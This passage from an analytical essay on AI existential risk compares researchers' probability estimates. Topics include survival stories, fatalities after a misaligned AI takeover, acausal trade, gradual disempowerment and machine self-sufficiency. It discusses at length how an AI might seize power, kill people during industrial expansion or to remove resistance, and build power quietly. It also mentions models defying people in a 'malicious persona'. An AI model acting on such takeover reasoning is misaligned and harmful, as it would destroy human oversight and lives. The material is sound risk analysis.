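The calculation will overstate the risk if there are other ways to survive. Leonard Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* describes a future with many powerful AI systems, where none can take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no single human has the power to destroy humanity, and large groups of people who wanted to would struggle to coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story.

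At even odds, a fifth layer halves the risk to 3.1 per cent. If that layer turned out to contain four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would fall to 0.4 per cent. Grossi concludes that nobody can put a sensible number on unknown ways to survive. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a related warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. Starting from survival stories has the same problem, because every added story makes destruction look less likely.

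Dung recommends estimating the risk twice, once by listing ways humanity could survive and once by listing ways it could be destroyed. The first estimate gives an upper bound on the risk and the second a lower bound, because either list may be incomplete. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate is wrong.

Even odds fail this test. *The Economics of p(doom)* starts from destruction and adds up two routes, a takeover by badly aligned AI and a takeover by well-aligned AI that nobody can correct:

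p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is badly aligned, and p₄ the chance that people cannot correct it even if it is well aligned. Setting all four to 50 per cent gives 18.75 per cent, three times the supposed upper bound of 6.25 per cent. The two calculations define doom slightly differently, but the gap comes mainly from how they divide up the future. Giving every step an even chance is therefore not neutral, because the result depends on which steps someone has chosen.

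Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, where an unlisted reason is possible but unlikely to matter. That reasoning works for parties because people know from experience why friends stay away, but nobody has any experience of surviving extremely powerful AI. Their figure is also an upper bound only if they have not overestimated how likely the stories on their list are.

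### Does the starting point matter?

The starting point should make no difference to someone who reasons consistently with probabilities. A 6.25 per cent chance of destruction is a 93.75 per cent chance of survival, whichever figure one calculates first. Finding a flaw in one account of how AI might destroy humanity makes that account less probable but does not refute the others. Similarly, a difficulty with each survival story does not show that all four will fail. As Dung argues, neither side may treat its own view as the default that others must refute.

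In practice, people's estimates depend on the possibilities they have considered. Someone who examines only stories of destruction will notice how speculative they are. Asking that person how humanity survives shows that optimism can be speculative too, since it may depend on a worldwide ban lasting thousands of years. This is the best reason to try the reversal, which is equally useful in the other direction for someone who has thought only about doom.

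A burden of proof can also be a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licensing system, AI companies must show that a product is safe before they release it. Under a liability system, they may release it and pay for any harm afterwards. The choice between these systems depends on how likely each kind of mistake is, how bad it would be, and whether anyone could undo it. So someone who thinks destruction is unlikely can still want companies to prove that their products are safe before release.

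The precautionary principle tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that it would lead to a ban. If each of 1,000 new systems carried a 0.01 per cent risk of destruction, the total risk would be about 9.5 per cent, but no single release would look dangerous enough to forbid. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes the next year's harder to stop, and that a decision-maker should count this as part of the risk, though they concede that real politicians may not.

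If someone assumes that humanity will survive, it also matters which survival story they rely on. A forecast in which extremely powerful AI makes everyone rich rules out both plateaus, so it depends entirely on alignment or oversight. If each story has even odds of holding, the risk of destruction is then 25 per cent instead of 6.25 per cent.

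## If AI systems took control, would humans still exist?

Cappelen and colleagues count a lasting loss of autonomy as destruction, so some humans might live on even if all four survival stories failed. The chance of human extinction through an AI takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that nobody survives it. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, the risk of extinction is nearly 10 per cent if a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, and 2.5 per cent if it would have a one-in-four chance of doing so.

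### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He also guesses that it would kill about half of the people alive at the time, averaged over the possible outcomes. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

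He counts it as extinction if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. He treats people who agree to become uploads as alive, but people whom an AI rewires into very different people without their informed consent as dead.

He considers three causes of death. The first is the takeover itself, since an AI might kill people to gain power or keep it. A weaker AI would have more reason to do so, because humans would threaten it more. The second is industrial expansion. Once in control, AI systems might build factories and power plants so fast that they boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere for materials. The third is an active motive to kill or drastically alter people, which an AI might acquire because humans feature so heavily in its training.

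### The cost of sparing humans

Greenblatt expects that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. Soares (2023) reaches the same conclusion about a truly indifferent AI in *But why would the AI kill us?* They disagree about whether complete indifference is likely. In this debate, an AI "cares" about humans if its goals give human survival some weight, whether or not it feels anything.

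Very slight caring might be enough, because sparing humans would be cheap. Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A delay costs something because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach for good. The farthest galaxies that anything leaving Earth today could reach are about 16 billion light years away. Leaving a year later shortens that reach by about one light year, which shrinks the reachable volume by a fraction of about

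3 × 1/16,000,000,000 ≈ 1/5,000,000,000.

This agrees with Greenblatt's claim that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually use. He thinks leaving Earth's environment intact would probably also take less than a billionth, while keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth. An AI that cared very slightly about human survival might therefore boil the oceans and keep humans in shelters.

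Paul Christiano had already made a similar argument. He estimated that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of total resources by killing humans. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and human societies spend far more than that on many minor goals.

An AI might care about human survival because of its training, or because others would reward it for keeping humans alive. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. If beings elsewhere in the universe valued human survival, an AI might spare humans, expecting those beings to promote its goals where they live.

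Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive of this kind, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive fails to save people. The chance that the AI has such a motive and it saves people is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent. He then lowers the chance of failure to 15 per cent because some AIs might care much more than slightly, which raises the result to 72 per cent. He also allows that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends up with a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

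### Adding up the risks

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Brings expected deaths to about 30% of people |
| The takeover itself | 5% | Brings expected deaths to about 25% of people |
| Active motives | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction.

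Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24 per cent. This counts some futures twice, since an AI could have more than one sufficient reason to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to extinction is

1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96) ≈ 22.5 per cent.

Either way, the result is close to Greenblatt's 25 per cent.

He assumes that, on average, about 35 per cent of people die in the futures where the species survives. This roughly matches his estimates for the separate causes. In those futures, industrial expansion kills an average of about 16 per cent of people, the takeover 21 per cent and active motives perhaps 3 per cent, which combine to about 36 per cent. Expected deaths across all futures are then about 51 per cent of people, with 25 per cent from extinction and 0.75 × 35 per cent from the other futures.

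The numbers are consistent, but they are guesses, and Greenblatt later became less optimistic. Replying to readers, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25 to 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at 25 per cent. If the extinction estimate also covers industrial expansion alone, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32 per cent.

### Would AI care even slightly?

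Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that an AI cares at all. A reader on Redwood Research's site put this chance at 10 to 15 per cent: about 1 per cent for preferences from training, 1 per cent for acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent for trade with aliens. Using 12.5 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the chance that a motive exists and works from 72 to 11 per cent.

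In his later replies, Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on humans, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would give it a reason to. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost the same as his original figure. But the 75 per cent is conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody offering more for some other outcome. Another reader objected that buyers might prefer humans frozen, or in a zoo designed for the buyers' purposes. Greenblatt also accepts that the two chances are correlated, since both depend on how common this kind of concern for weaker beings is. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84 per cent.

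In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) thinks that we shouldn't expect a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight just because it would be giving up very little. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because you ask. One reader suggested a closer analogy, in which a billionaire has seized a company that earned its founder $77 a year, and the founder asks for the same amount as a pension. Humans would likewise be asking to keep something they already had. A human billionaire might well agree to that, but an AI might not distinguish it from a request for a gift.

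A further objection is that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a slight share of one's resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents need not spend 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples, and might just buy peaches. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans, other things being equal, but prefer an extra galaxy to humans. A billionth of its resources could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars.

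Greenblatt replies that he means an AI willing to give up that fraction however rich it becomes. He argues that most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, so this kind of concern is natural enough that an AI could plausibly have it too. His critics think it is peculiar to humans. Humans are the only known example of minds that could make such a choice, which is too little evidence to justify much confidence in either 85 per cent or 10 per cent.

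Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared about humans would probably do so in the wrong way. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that small departures from what developers want can become large as an AI becomes more capable. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who love nature might still want to remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them too. If it valued "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or it might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for ever. *Resources for Chapter 5*, also in the supplement, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so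 an AI would be unlikely to keep them because they were useful.

These are better arguments against a good future than against survival. A humanity stuck with the values of the 2020s would still exist, and an edited one might, depending on the edits. Soares has also acknowledged that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says most people would call this death. Some of the disagreement with Greenblatt is therefore about which outcomes count as survival.

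### Rivalry, impatience and resistance

An AI that cared slightly about humans might still let everyone die if it had rivals. Suppose two AI systems each double their industrial capacity every month. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, it will be half the size of the other. The delay would barely affect AI systems as a whole, but the one that paused could lose a war because of it. The two could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, if they could trust one another. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead.

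Impatience could have a similar effect. A perfectly patient AI would lose roughly one part in 60 billion from a month's delay. An AI that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent, more than 200 million times as much. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are also less likely to take over. They would gain less from a plan that takes a long time, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

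Greenblatt also doubts that killing people would help an AI much. Human coups usually kill a small share of the population, and an AI that could build up power quietly would risk provoking a response if it started killing. Critics reply that the leaders of a coup need people to rule, while an AI might not. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. In one model of a war between Russia and the United States, the toll is much higher, at more than 5 billion deaths. If the model is right, he may have underestimated the deaths from a violent takeover, though not necessarily the chance of extinction.

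John Clark Levin thinks that outcomes between few deaths and extinction are unlikely. He argues that people would resist if machines began boiling the oceans, and that they would either defeat the AI early or be exterminated to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, although about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak because passengers are all in one place, while humans are spread around the world. His point about resistance also matters less once an AI has effectively all the power, as Greenblatt assumes. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that such an AI could have several superintelligent guards for every human.

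Levin is also pessimistic because a rogue AI might not weigh gains against losses at all. When today's models defy people, he says, they have often lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. A more capable system in that state might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

Levin gives a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo. These figures include futures without a takeover. If AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. That figure would fit if takeovers made up none of the 63 per cent and all of the other 37, and the middle group lost half its people on average, since (29 + 4)/37 is 0.89. On that reading, his two clusters mostly correspond to futures without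 a takeover and futures with one, and a takeover would seldom leave many survivors. But he combines extinction with the survival of a remnant, so he gives no separate probability of extinction.

MacAskill is more hopeful. In 2026 he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that the human species continues beyond 2100 is more than 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. He estimates that present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, and the species could survive on far less. Only a few AI systems would have to care about human survival, and they might do so out of nostalgia, to keep promises to human allies, or to study people. However, they could protect humans only if the other systems let them, which again depends on whether AI systems can coordinate.

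| Person | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | AI disempowers humanity | Over 50%, perhaps 80% or more, that the species lasts beyond 2100 |
| Greenblatt (original figures) | Misaligned AI takes over | 75% that the species survives the next 300 years; half of people die |
| Christiano | AI takes over | About 50% that billions die |
| Levin | AI takes over | About 89% of people die |
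| Yudkowsky and Soares | Somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods | Everyone dies |

MacAskill and Greenblatt give similar chances of human survival, but MacAskill's estimate also covers peaceful losses of control, and it applies to a shorter period. Greenblatt's 25 per cent seems a reasonable, if rough, middle estimate for extinction after a takeover. The estimate would be much higher if AI systems were likely to be completely indifferent to humans.

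### Losing control without a takeover

People might also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after anyone.

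Each step could be a sensible response to competition. A company that insisted on human managers might lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept AI out of its army might fall behind its rivals. Every AI system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that this loss of influence could begin while people still have jobs, because workers will first compete with teams of humans working with AI assistants. Competition will favour those teams if they are more efficient, even if their output reflects human values less well.

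Attempts to protect people in one part of society could weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income. People would then depend on the state instead of employers, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less attentive to their citizens. An AI-run police force could also make protest much less effective.

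Disempowerment can be relative, where people stay rich but their share of influence shrinks, or absolute, where they struggle to meet basic needs. Over centuries, relative disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose people start with all of an economy's income, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and their share shrinks by 10 per cent a year. Their income falls by only 1 per cent a year, which they might hardly notice. After a century they would have 37 per cent of their original income and about 0.003 per cent of the economy. If AI systems bid up the price of land and energy, people might be unable to buy food long before then.

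In the past, a society could only treat its members so badly before it harmed itself. A state that let most of its people starve would lose its workers and soldiers, and a culture that destroyed its followers would die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these limits would disappear if AI systems kept the state and the culture going. Humanity's long record of survival would then be a poor guide to its future, because people who survived in the past could usually find land and feed themselves.

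The paper concludes only that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction. It quotes a much stronger forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and then dies out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He assigns 40 of those 50 percentage points to a handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. For his forecast to come true, industries would have to be able to run entirely without people, and governments and the public would have to fail to stop them in the very little time available.

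Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but hardly any that slows it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so political movements, bans or serious conflict could arise long before disempowerment was complete. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. This explains why resistance might fail, but doesn't establish that it would. Resistance that came too late to succeed could also turn a peaceful loss of influence into the kind of fight that Levin expects to end in extermination.

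Delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower humans. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may keep the right to overrule AI systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can change the arrangement. These safeguards work only while somebody can use them. A legal right to switch off the systems that grow and deliver food would be of little use to people who had forgotten how to grow and deliver it themselves.

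### Living at the discretion of others

The human species could survive a takeover that killed nearly everyone. If an AI kept 10,000 people in a reserve and let the other 99.9999 per cent of humanity die, humans would not be extinct. If the reserve held 4,000 people, humanity would be extinct under the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition, but not under Greenblatt's.

How long such a population lasted would depend on the hazard rate under its keepers. They might be able to cure any disease and deflect any asteroid, and if their goals never changed, humans might be safer than ever. But the humans could do nothing if those goals did change. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each decade that the keepers decide to use the space for something else. The population then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 74 per cent chance of lasting the 300 years that Greenblatt considers,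 and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

Survival would not guarantee a good life. MacAskill thinks that in most futures where humans lose control, they feel fairly content about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a bleaker possibility, in which people resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and sheltered by a system they neither understand nor influence. Some motives that might lead an AI to keep humans alive, such as scientific curiosity, would give it no reason to treat them well.

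For the species to survive, AI systems in control would also have to let people have children. Greenblatt's argument is mainly about respecting the wishes of people already alive, and an AI could do that while preventing further births. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, since humans would still be alive. But without new ways of extending life or creating people, the species would end when the last person died, a little over a century after births stopped.

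## Could intelligent life continue without humans?

Intelligent life from Earth might continue after humans go extinct. Machines could carry on, or another animal could eventually evolve the ability to build a civilisation. Total extinction would require humans to die out and neither of these to happen, so it can't be more likely than human extinction and may be far less likely.

### How machines change the hazards

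Most known threats to humanity work by harming living bodies. Machines cannot catch diseases and do not need harvests, so an engineered pandemic, or the famine after a nuclear war, could kill every human and leave computers and factories intact. Machines can also operate without air or liquid water. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers a largely machine-run industry beyond Earth technically conceivable once AI can plan, operate robots and manage supply chains at least as well as human experts. On Mars, machines could get carbon, hydrogen and oxygen from carbon dioxide and water ice, and might also find nuclear fuel. But a settlement there might depend heavily on Earth for energy, equipment and complex parts for most of its construction, and a disaster on Earth during those years could end the settlement too.

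An AI model is also a file, so its operators can keep copies at many sites and restart it from any that survives. If each of five sites has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed in some period, and the causes are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But identical copies share the same flaws. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw disables every copy, the total risk is just over 1 per cent, about a thousand times higher, and adding more sites hardly reduces it.

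People's immune systems differ, so a disease that kills one person may spare another. A machine civilisation could get similar protection by running AI systems of several different designs. However, these systems may also have different goals, which makes war between them more likely, and a war could destroy factories they all need.

Machines are also much harder to replace than people. A few thousand humans with simple tools might be enough to rebuild the species, because bodies heal and reproduce and food grows in most soils. Making an advanced chip takes a worldwide industry, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) describes how few companies control some of the stages. The Dutch firm ASML is uniquely important for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC is central to manufacturing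 and packaging them, and a small group of Korean and American firms makes the fastest memory. Designing a modern chip also requires specialised software, and according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), three companies are its main suppliers. Because every essential stage is needed, if a disaster destroyed one that could not be replaced, the surviving AI systems could run only until their chips wore out.

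### Stability over millions of years

A machine civilisation that overcame these weaknesses might last for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Human institutions change partly because people die and their replacements understand the founders' aims differently. A digital institution could store its aims exactly. For example, it might keep three copies of a record, compare them regularly and correct any copy that disagreed with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given place between checks, the chance that at least two copies have the error is about

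3 × (10^−6)^2 = 3 × 10^−12,

or three in a trillion. More copies would make it smaller still. The institution could also store minds that understood the original aims, and restart them from time to time to check whether its current AI systems had drifted. If it had no serious rivals, it could prevent rebellions, and widely scattered copies would protect it from natural disasters.

To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, a civilisation needs an average hazard rate of about one in ten million a year. That is roughly a hundred times lower than 1 in 87,000 a year, the upper limit that humanity's past survival suggests for natural risks. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to think that technology could achieve such a rate, but they don't show that anyone will achieve it. Comparing copies removes random errors but preserves any mistake present at the start. The argument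 works best for an institution that already dominates everyone else, so it offers less reassurance about a world of competing AI systems.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, doubts extreme stability because new technology has repeatedly upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a great deal of new technology in a short time. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and AI might remove that limit by making rulers immortal. Even so, extreme stability is more plausible after the period of rapid change than during it. People who kept control of AI could also use the same methods to protect a human civilisation.

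### Why self-sufficiency is the threshold

Machines can outlast humanity only if they can do without human labour. An older AI Impacts post applies this to the fear that an AI might suddenly kill everyone. AI systems need electricity, and people run the power plants that supply it, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the machines that support it, such as chips, power stations, factories and robots.

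At first, the AI systems would mainly have to maintain existing infrastructure, using robots to repair the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The systems might increase their numbers for a while by making their software more efficient, but they would eventually need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power sources for them. Over longer periods, the systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the pollution and heat from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

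AI could have all the necessary abilities and still not meet Cotra's definition, which also depends on how widely people have deployed the AI. If humans were still maintaining the power stations when humanity died out, the AI might be unable to build enough robots before the electricity failed, although it might find another solution.

The date when AI becomes self-sufficient therefore affects the risk of total extinction from causes unrelated to AI. Suppose there is a 0.01 per cent chance each year that a pandemic kills every human. If AI becomes self-sufficient in 10 years, the chance that such a pandemic comes first is about 0.1 per cent. If it takes 50 years, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A pandemic before then would leave Earth without intelligent life unless it evolved again, but the machines would survive a later one.

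Dependence on people gives an AI a reason not to kill all of them, but it doesn't prevent a takeover. Cotra points out that AI systems might control the world while humans still did essential physical work, and might trick or force people into building whatever the systems needed to become self-sufficient. Dependence also wouldn't protect people from an AI that miscalculates or lapses into the kind of malicious persona that Levin fears.

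### How near is it?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. On that forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AI population could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated the forecast with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

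They agree that AI is far from self-sufficient now. In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that in every major sector of the economy, output would still fall to zero without humans. A combine harvester makes a farm much more productive, but it would stand idle if nobody were there to run the farm. Cotra distinguishes three stages in the automation of a sector:

- **Adequacy:** machines can produce at least something without humans.
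- **Parity:** removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the humans.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would increase output.

Cotra thinks AI systems are close to adequacy in AI research and may already have reached it. This would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it. The threshold for outlasting humanity is adequacy in AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. She expects that to come later, after AI systems have sped up AI research and can learn physical skills from much less data.

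Much of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots are not yet useful. Cotra suspects that their main weakness is their software, in which case better AI could quickly make them capable. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and a cut finger heals. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Simpler machines have also spread more slowly than Lee expected. He once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company he had visited was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

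The number of robots also matters. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against relying on this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year.

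If a huge surge in demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the industry could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These figures assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots building more robots, which would eventually speed up the expansion. They also assume fairly simple hands. If many manufacturers copied Tesla's current design, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

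Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now do the work that sustains the AI population. If replacing them took 30 million robots, factories making 10 million a year could build enough in three years, if the robots lasted that long. If each robot wore out after a year, there would never be more than 10 million in use. Durability, which Lee worries about, may therefore matter as much as the production rate.

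Lee's other main doubt is about unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know how to adjust particular machines and fix particular faults. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could recover the rest by reading and experimenting. The profit motive is strong for chips, which are in short supply, but weaker for the thousands of less valuable products that chip factories depend on.

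Automating almost all work could increase economic output enormously and still leave machines unable to survive without people. Lee expects companies to use specialised robots for 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as moving a box of parts or repairing a machine. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be there to do the last 1 per cent of the work. Cotra also considers a route that avoids humanoid robots, in which superintelligent AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might be possible but could take decades to develop.

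AI's rapid progress at mental work supports Cotra's forecast, and the slow spread of robots supports Lee's. Ten years seems too early for a central estimate, because self-sufficient machines would have to do every essential physical task without people, and the evidence that they could is much weaker than the evidence of AI's intellectual ability. But Lee's median also falls well before 2100, so both think it more likely than not that machines will be able to outlast humanity by the end of this century.

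### Could another species take our place?

If humanity died out, intelligent life could still return through evolution. William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), say that Earth will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. They think it more likely than not that nonhuman life would develop a civilisation in that time if only *Homo sapiens* died out. They also give roughly even odds that aliens would settle our region of space if no intelligent life from Earth did. Aliens would not prevent total extinction, which concerns only life from Earth, but they might make that extinction a smaller loss to the universe.

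The philosopher Andreas Mogensen is less confident that intelligence would return. Some features, such as eyes and flight, have evolved several times in separate lineages, which biologists call convergence. Cumulative technological culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it, lets people build machines that nobody could invent alone. In a symposium that Tremlett organised on the effective altruism movement's online forum (Tremlett 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*), Mogensen said he finds it reasonably plausible that this kind of culture is not convergent, for the reasons the philosopher Russell Powell gives in his book *Contingency and Convergence*.

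A species could be very intelligent and still never invent metalworking. Octopuses, which evolved their intelligence separately from mammals and birds, are good at solving problems. But most live alone and die at about the time their eggs hatch, so their young cannot learn from them.

The odds of re-evolution depend on how often technological species arise. If they arise on average once in 500 million years of animal life, and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 500 million years is

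1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 per cent.

If the average is once in 5 billion years, the chance is less than 10 per cent. The first figure fits MacAskill and Trammell's view and the second fits Mogensen's, but the single example of humanity is too little evidence to choose between them.

The chance that intelligence would re-evolve also depends on which other species survive. A virus that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees, which already use tools and learn from one another. Our ancestors separated from theirs only about 6 or 7 million years ago, a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years that remain. This makes re-evolution more plausible after a human pandemic than the record of all animal life suggests. A catastrophe that killed most mammals, as mirror bacteria might, would remove that advantage.

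If a disaster killed only humans, a 50% chance that another technological species would evolve seems reasonable, though little evidence supports any particular number. That species would also have to survive the kinds of threats that killed humans, including pathogens and weapons of its own.

### Estimates of total extinction

The 2025 symposium accompanied a debate about whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the future if we survive. The debate concerned the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, and several participants gave probabilities. MacAskill gave another figure in a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post. These estimates are for different events.

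| Person and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A forum user called finm, March 2025 | Earth-originating intelligent life, including AI, dies out this century | Much less than 1% |
| MacAskill, March 2025 | Earth-originating intelligent life passes a point of no return on the way to extinction this century | 1–5% |
| Greg Colbourn, March 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out the biosphere this century, if no well-enforced global moratorium prevents it | About 90% |
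| MacAskill, May 2026 | An event by 2100 prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | Below 1% |

Colbourn, a donor and advocate for the campaign group Pause AI, gave an estimate at least 90 times finm's, partly because they define extinction differently. Finm counts surviving AI as intelligent life and found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that AI itself would not survive. Colbourn doubts that AI successors would count as life or matter morally, so he would consider a planet with only machines extinct. If finm agreed that AI would almost certainly destroy the biosphere but expected the AI to survive, both estimates could be correct. Toby Tremlett, who organised the symposium, wanted the debate to treat a world with many non-conscious AI systems and no humans as extinct, although this was not in its wording.

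Finm and MacAskill disagree about more than definitions. MacAskill's point of no return takes into account that another species might build a civilisation after humans. In his example, a disaster this century kills humans and most other mammals, no technological species ever evolves again, and all life on Earth ends within a billion years or so. If humans died out but another species later built a civilisation, finm's event would have happened and MacAskill's would not. Setting aside disasters that doom intelligent life this century but take longer to kill it, MacAskill's event should therefore be less likely than finm's, yet he gave it a higher probability.

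MacAskill's 2026 figure is even lower, although it covers more outcomes. The 2026 wording also includes a civilisation that survives but can never leave the solar system, which the 2025 wording excluded. In Hutchinson's discussion, MacAskill gave two reasons for the low figure: AI would spread to the stars in essentially all cases where it disempowered humanity, and technological life would probably evolve again if a biological catastrophe killed everyone. He held similar views in 2025, so these reasons don't explain the change. He had introduced the earlier range with "idk" (I don't know), so it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

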